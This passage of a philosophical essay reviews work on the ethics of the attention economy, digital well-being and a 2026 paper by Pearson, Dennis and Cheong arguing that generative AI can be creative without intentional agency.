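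That criticism is serious because people can deliberate only about things they notice, so anyone who controls a person's attention has some control over all her choices. A company that earns money from attention has a reason to test many versions of a feature and keep the one that holds people longest, whether or not they would approve of it on reflection. The successful versions will often be those that work before a person has thought about whether to continue. The company then wrongs her even if she enjoys the feed and comes to no measurable harm, because it has exploited her weaknesses to make a decision that was hers. The argument can therefore hold even though it is uncertain whether social media damages mental health. Bhargava and Velasquez rely more on harm in *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021), arguing that companies which addict their users harm them in a way that is both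 demeaning and exploitative, and that this raises moral problems which cigarettes and alcohol do not.

If the wrong is that users lose control, the obvious remedy is to give them more control. Bombaerts and colleagues consider this response important but think it adopts the companies' own concept of attention as a limited resource that each individual ought to manage. Critics and companies then disagree mainly about who should control that resource.

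The authors propose a Buddhist alternative that treats attention as a practice people can train, with a moral side from the start. They use three elements of the eightfold path. Right effort means telling desirable states of mind from undesirable ones. Right concentration allows a person to stop the flow she is caught up in, and right mindfulness helps her attend to the present situation while keeping a general direction in mind.

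A man who has turned off his notifications might still choose to read about a distant war until two in the morning. A defender of autonomy may not object, because the man chose to keep reading. A Buddhist could still ask whether the reading is making him better able to respond to other people's suffering, or only angrier.

Training one's attention is hard work, though, and the individual has to do most of it. The proposal could easily put the burden back on users. Dennis had objected to this in the CHT's guidelines, which already recommended mindfulness. Bombaerts and colleagues recognise the problem and leave two tensions for further research, between comfort and effort and between individual and collective approaches.

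Persuasive technology prompted the paper, but the reasons it gives for preferring the Buddhist concept are ethical, and the concept is far older than the platforms. One could argue that the attention economy has itself disrupted the concept of attention by putting a price on it, but showing this would require a history of how people thought about attention before advertisers began to buy it.

A group of 55 authors, including Dennis, later took up the argument in a preprint, *From an attention economy to an ecology of attending. A manifesto* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2024). They support efforts to regulate the technology but think these efforts seldom address the wider system in which people attend to things. Dennis is also an author of the published version, *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2025).

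They use "ecology" to mean that attention depends on people's bodies, technologies and moral outlooks, so a new setting in an app changes only a small part of it. They also say that attention should be used to relieve suffering rather than gratify desires. This is much more demanding than the autonomy critique, which leaves people free to waste an evening if they want to. A government could hardly require platforms to promote this aim without deciding for its citizens what their attention is for. A right to attention might be easier to protect in law. Fortney (2025) discusses this right in *The Attention Economy and The Right to Attention*, drawing on Theravāda and Mahāyāna Buddhist thought.

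### A defence of the business model

Peter Königs, a philosopher at TU Dortmund and Dennis's co-editor on a recent book, is much less worried about the platforms. In *In Defense of 'Surveillance Capitalism'* (2024), he argues that critics exaggerate the harm done by companies such as Google and YouTube and overlook the benefits of their services.

*Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, an ethical assessment, describes the attention economy as a market in which people get media in exchange for their attention. Commercial television worked in a similar way. This arrangement has much in its favour, since somebody who could not afford a subscription gets the same search engine and videos as somebody rich. The evidence of harm is disputed, as Dennis himself says. Stray and colleagues also found no effect on well-being when they changed people's feeds. That result is evidence against the view that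 feed ranking does great damage, although the participants still had their like buttons, so the study did not test the effect of removing them.

The autonomy critique is harder to answer because it does not depend on harm. One reply is that novelists and preachers also try to hold people's attention, and nobody thinks they violate anyone's freedom. But most readers are glad, on reflection, that a novel kept them up, while some people are not glad they spent an evening on TikTok. Whether Google's timers are a reasonable response depends largely on how many such people there are and how hard they find it to stop. If many cannot stop when they want to, Dennis is right that the timers mainly protect Google.

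### *The Future of Digital Well-Being*

*The Future of Digital Well-Being* (2026), edited by Dennis and Königs, has twelve chapters by philosophers, psychologists and communication researchers. The publisher announced a publication date of about 7 September 2026. Dennis and Königs wrote the introduction. Dennis also wrote a chapter with Lyanne Uhlhorn that compares definitions of digital well-being, and one with Joseph Sta. Maria that offers a Neo-Confucian response to "digital McMindfulness". Critics use "McMindfulness" for meditation sold as self-help without its ethical content, so the chapter addresses a worry close to the one about *Attention as Practice*. Other chapters cover AI companions and digital twins, and Emma Gordon writes about the fear that digital lives make people lose touch with reality.

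With Daan Annemans, Dennis was an executive editor of *Reimagining Digital Well-Being* (Annemans, Dennis and colleagues), a report for designers and policymakers. One of its industry experts, Kenneth Schlenker, is from Opal, which makes an app for blocking other apps. Dennis criticised this kind of self-regulation tool in 2021, but he also said that such tools deserve support for as long as the platforms stay as they are.

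In another chapter of the book with Königs, Bartek Chomanski argues that restricting political news on social media enhances digital well-being. This may well be true of individual users, but it is in some tension with the concerns of the 2023 chapter on democracy, because citizens who see less political news may also know less about what their government is doing.

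## Generative AI and the concept of creativity, 2026

In the papers on well-being, Dennis and his co-authors mostly recommend old ideas for reasons that would hold without social media. Generative AI is a better test of the programme's claim that technology can unsettle a concept. In January 2026 Dennis posted a paper on generative AI and creativity with Marc Cheong and the lead author, James S. Pearson, a philosopher at the University of Lisbon. They argue that something can be creative without acting intentionally. Within months they rewrote the paper, keeping this conclusion but changing much of the argument for it.

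### Why some philosophers require intentions

Psychologists usually count a product as creative if it is new and valuable, which is known in psychology as "the standard definition" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Creativity*, 2023). A product need only be new to its maker, so Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first. The value condition excludes things that are new but worthless, such as a meaningless string of letters.

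The philosopher Berys Gaut gives the example of somebody who knocks over a set of paints and happens to produce a beautiful and original picture. The picture meets the standard definition, but few people would say that the person had been creative. Gaut, Dustin Stokes and Elliot Samuel Paul therefore add a condition about how the thing came to exist. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong call it the Intentional Agency Condition (IAC), the requirement that only conscious, purposeful action can be creative.

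Paul and Stokes give the fullest defence in *Attributing Creativity*. They begin with how people justify calling something creative. If a friend asks why Jackson Pollock's *White Light* is creative, a good answer will probably mention how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, and what he wanted to express. They also consider which sentences sound wrong. "That sunset is creative" is close to nonsense, however lovely the sunset, and it is just as odd to say that Picasso's *Guernica* is creative but that nobody is responsible for it. They explain this by treating "creative" as a term of praise. It makes sense to praise people only for what they are responsible for, and nobody is responsible for a sunset.

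Paul and Stokes then imagine a world whose inhabitants produce the equivalents of our art and technology by pure instinct, as easily as we breathe. They think this world would contain no creativity. This is the least persuasive part of their case, because a reader who is willing to call an image model creative will probably call these people creative too. Paul and Stokes accept that none of their arguments is conclusive by itself.

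Gaut's own version of the condition requires more than an intention. The creator must have "flair", which means acting with a purpose, understanding the field, exercising judgement and evaluating the work along the way. In 2021, Stokes and Paul applied the general idea to AI in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*. They showed readers a series of striking images, then revealed that the "artist" was a computer program. They expected readers to keep admiring the images but hesitate to call the program creative.

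The IAC has never had universal support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more philosophers explicitly endorse an agency requirement than any other condition on the creative process, but only a handful do. Many psychologists do not mention it. Some philosophers regard evolution as creative. Currie and Turner's *Creativity Without Agency* (2023) challenges the link between creativity and agency without relying on generative AI.

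### The January version

In the first version, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong used conceptual engineering to ask what purpose the word "creative" serves. They answered that it helps people find and encourage reliable sources of new and valuable things, and that the IAC once served this purpose. That is plausible, because when nearly every such source was human, someone who had made a good thing on purpose was more likely to make another than someone who had made one by accident. Now that AI systems also produce new and valuable things, they argued, the IAC biases people's judgements of AI output. They proposed replacing it with a consistency requirement, under which a source is creative if it reliably produces such things.

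The charge of bias is hard to prove. *Creative Agents* (Moruzzi, 2023), a survey-based study, found that people rated artificial systems lower than humans on both agency and creativity, and that those who saw less agency tended to see less creativity. But anyone who accepts the IAC will think those people are right. A better test would show people the same picture with different labels and ask how good it is. If they liked it less when they believed a machine had made it, that would look like bias. A lower rating for creativity would not settle whether they were biased, since whether the maker matters to creativity is the point in dispute.

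The paper proposes keeping the IAC for some cases, such as love letters. A love letter is supposed to express what the sender feels, so it matters whether anybody meant it. It is less clear that this has to do with creativity. In Rostand's play, Cyrano writes Christian's letters to Roxane, and they are dishonest but inventive. Intention may be necessary for sincerity but not for creativity, in which case love letters are not an exception.

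### Creativity as an ability

The revised version, *Creativity Reconsidered*, appeared between 3 March and 18 June 2026. The AI news index PulseAugur lists it as a replacement for the earlier text in an entry titled *Generative AI challenges traditional views of creativity, paper argues*. *Creativity Reconsidered* drops conceptual engineering and the local exceptions, and argues simply that philosophers should abandon the IAC. Its argument now depends on which theory best explains how people already use the word "creativity", rather than on bias or the word's social purpose. Pearson (2026) separately explored something like the exceptions in an April talk about "AI-inapt" kinds of creative writing. He thinks there are good reasons to believe that language models cannot produce such works independently, though they may still encroach on these genres.

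The new proposal starts from Langland-Hassan's suggestion, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, that a creative system is "tuned" to its products. When someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise, neither by accident nor because the guitar intended it. Training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and experience tunes a songwriter. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong like this idea but think tuning is not enough for creativity, because a well-tuned machine might paint one picture and break down, or paint the same picture for ever.

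They therefore define creativity as an ability. A creative agent has already produced at least one new and valuable thing, and its internal organisation would let it produce more without relying on chance. Observers have to infer this ability, and several kinds of evidence can support the inference:

- The agent succeeds repeatedly.
- Its products are neither random nor merely the result of following a formula.
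- It states an intention beforehand and then carries it out, or can explain afterwards what it did.
- Somebody designed it to make new and valuable things.
- It adapts when it meets an obstacle.

None of these is necessary. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but *Wuthering Heights* took planning and involved many smaller creative feats, so a reader can reasonably conclude that she could have written another good book.

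This is an attractive way to explain why intentions seem so important. When somebody announces a plan and succeeds, luck is a much less likely explanation. This explanation also allows a different reading of the Pollock example, in which the friend who describes how Pollock worked may be giving evidence that the painting was no fluke. She can do this without holding that creativity requires intention.

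The paper also needs to explain praise. It suggests that "creative" expresses approval, which becomes praise when the creator is a person who deserves credit. This seems right about evaluative language, since people speak well of a wine without thinking the wine deserves credit. But it does not explain why "that sunset is creative" sounds so strange, since people approve of sunsets too. The paper would have to say that a sunset lacks the right kind of organisation, which is harder to say of evolution.

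The table applies the IAC, the ability view and the product-first view to four cases. On the product-first view, anyone or anything that makes something new and valuable is creative, regardless of the process.

| Case | IAC | Product-first view | Ability view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody spills paint and it forms a beautiful, original picture | Not creative, because it was an accident | Creative | Not creative, because it was a fluke |
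| A monkey at a typewriter occasionally types a good, original poem | Not creative, because it did not intend a poem | Creative | Not creative, because the typing is random |
| A black box keeps producing masterpieces but cannot explain them | Unknown, unless we learn whether it acts intentionally | Creative | Creative, because it succeeds so consistently |
| An image model produces new and valuable pictures | Not creative, if it lacks conscious intentions | Creative | Creative, if it can keep doing so without mere repetition |

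The ability view gives the most natural answers about the paint and the monkey, and it can also accommodate the black box. The image model case is less decisive, because anyone who already denies that AI is creative will reject the view's answer.

Another objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that creativity is not only an ability, because creative people must also be disposed to use it. We would not call someone creative if they could write fine poems but never did, despite many opportunities. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong avoid this extreme case by requiring at least one actual product, but they still seem committed to saying that a person who wrote one good poem at twenty and never bothered again remains creative at sixty. An image model meets the disposition requirement better than this person does, since it makes a picture whenever somebody asks.

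### What the word searches show

Paul and Stokes rely partly on what sounds odd to say, so it matters whether people still find it odd to call AI creative. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong searched for phrases such as "creative AI" in Google Books, whose Ngram Viewer plots how often a phrase occurs in books from each year, and in News on the Web, a corpus of online journalism. They found that people increasingly describe AI as creative, but they present the results as suggestive rather than conclusive.

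The plotted data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they mostly show how people wrote before they had much experience of generative AI. The trend may well have continued, but it could also have reversed as people grew tired of machine-made pictures. The paper also acknowledges that "creative AI" can occur in denials, such as "there is no such thing as creative AI". Elsewhere, the phrase might refer to software for creative work, as "creative software" does. People also write far more about AI than they used to, so almost any phrase containing the word will have become more common. The share of writing about AI that calls it creative would be a more useful figure.

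At most, then, the searches show that "creative" and "AI" are now commonly used together. They cannot show whether writers mean "creative" literally or think the AI has intentions. The paper gets better support from philosophers who call AI creative while explicitly denying that it is conscious. These philosophers clearly do not treat the IAC as part of the word's meaning, although they are a small and unusual group of speakers.

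### Pseudo-creativity, projection and borrowed intentions

People who deny that AI is creative can say that the word "creative" is misapplied to AI because it has only pseudo-creativity, something that looks like the real thing. The psychologist Mark Runco (2025) writes of the "ostensible creativity of AI", and Thomson-Jones develops a philosophical version of this view in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She accepts that generative AI makes genuinely new things and that following rules need not prevent creativity. But she thinks rule-bound production is creative only when it involves agency, which these systems only appear to have.

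Pearson, Dennis and Cheong object that this position is too prescriptive, because it requires many ordinary speakers and experts to be wrong about a word they use competently, though they do not claim to refute it. How serious this objection is depends on what a theory of creativity is for. Biologists were right to correct people who called whales fish, but they had discovered facts about whales, whereas the two sides here may agree on all the facts about an image model. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) distinguish functionalist and ontological perspectives on creativity, and conclude that AI agents show creativity in the functionalist sense but lack key aspects of it in the ontological sense. If they are right, the dispute is partly about which of these should be called creativity.

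Another reply is that people call AI creative because they wrongly imagine that it has intentions. People readily treat machines as if they had minds. Moruzzi's correlation fits this explanation, but Pearson, Dennis and Cheong point out that it does not show that people ascribe agency first and creativity afterwards. They also cite a 2025 survey by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, in which most Americans did not believe that AI was conscious. This supports their case only a little, because someone can deny in a survey that a chatbot is conscious and still react to it as if it were. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong accept that some projection probably occurs and ask for more research. They add that critics may be projecting too, by imagining more conscious planning in human artists than there usually is.

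The remaining reply is that the real intentions behind AI's products are those of the programmers, the people who selected the training data and the users who write the prompts. The authors answer that none of these people can accurately foresee what the system will make. That answer is not enough, because artists often do not foresee what they will make either. If Pollock did not need to foresee where each drop would land, a person writing a prompt does not need to foresee exactly what the system will produce. Some philosophers even hold that creativity requires some ignorance of the result, since a person who could already see the finished poem would have nothing left to create.

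The paper's better answer is that most users contribute little. A person who types "a calm still life in blue" has decided very little about the picture, and some systems rewrite the prompt before using it, so the system determines most of the result. This implies that the answer should vary with the user's contribution, and the paper allows that an artist who trains a small model on chosen images and then prompts it may be a different case.

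### Whether AI lacks intentional agency

The argument starts from the premise that generative AI seems creative but is incapable of intentional agency. If AI were capable of intentional agency, it would not be a counterexample to the IAC. The authors say they are neutral on whether intentional agency requires consciousness, but if it does not, AI systems that pursue goals may have intentional agency.

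They can avoid outright contradiction because their definition of the IAC includes the word "conscious". If AI is not conscious, it fails that condition whatever one thinks about agency in general. But this makes the IAC stronger than the condition Paul and Stokes defend. Paul and Stokes require the creator's agency to play a non-trivial part in the process, but do not say it must be conscious. Paul and Stokes could therefore keep their condition and still allow, at least in principle, that an unconscious machine is creative.

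Helliwell (2025) has already explored this route in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, which argues that the usual reasons for requiring agency for creativity do not support requiring intentional action, and that a minimal agency directed towards an end would be enough. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) had earlier tried to build such agency into a model of creative systems. In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, they noted that creative systems generally could not explain why they were creating anything without referring to their designers' goals.

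The ability view is closer to Helliwell's position than it first appears. To exclude the monkey, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong require a creative agent to produce its work in a goal-directed way, which a defender of agency could reasonably call a minimal agency condition. The requirement also creates a problem for their use of evolution as an example of something people call creative because of its long record of success. They say elsewhere that evolution, unlike AI, is blind and has no goal in advance. Either creativity does not require goals, and they need another way to rule out chance, or evolution is not creative in their sense.

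So the paper gives good reasons to drop the demand for *conscious* intention. It gives much weaker reasons to drop agency altogether.

### A proof by an AI model

Mathematics is a useful test because the value of a proof does not depend on what its author meant or felt. Suppose an AI model produces a proof that settles an important open problem, and two researchers then check and simplify it.

The proof is new and valuable, so on the product-first view the model is creative. On the ability view, a single proof resembles Brontë's single novel. A long argument in which every step has to be right is hardly a fluke, so it is evidence of an ability even if the model has proved nothing else. But a program can also find a new result by working mechanically through a huge number of cases, and the paper does not count mere rule-following as creative. To tell whether the model did this, the researchers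 would have to know something about how it found the proof.

The researchers did not know the proof in advance, so it is awkward to say that the creativity is really theirs. It also seems less strange to say "the proof is creative, but nobody deserves credit for the main idea" than to say the same about Einstein and relativity. If the sentence about the proof makes sense, something can be creative without anyone deserving credit for it, as Pearson, Dennis and Cheong believe.

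The case gives less support to their January concern that the IAC distorts people's assessment of what AI makes. A mathematician can deny that the model is creative and still check its proof, use it and ask for another. The distortion is more likely in painting or fiction, where there is no similar check and people's idea of the maker may affect how good they think the work is.

### The kind of disruption involved

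The January argument best fits what the programme calls conceptual misalignment, though this is an interpretation. There is no conceptual gap, because people already have a word they can apply to AI, and the argument does not involve two conflicting concepts that both fit. The concept can still be applied, but it no longer serves its purpose, because people who apply "creative" according to the IAC will overlook sources of things they value.

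The revision fits less comfortably. If people have always used "creative" for an inferred ability, AI has left the concept unchanged and exposed a mistake in some philosophers' theory of it. The mistake was easy to miss while almost everything with the ability also had intentions. That would be a disrupted conception, in the sense Hopster and colleagues borrow from Rawls. But if the word once implied intention and is now losing that implication, the concept itself is changing. Deciding between these requires knowing what people meant by "creative" before generative AI, which a count of how often they wrote "creative AI" cannot show.
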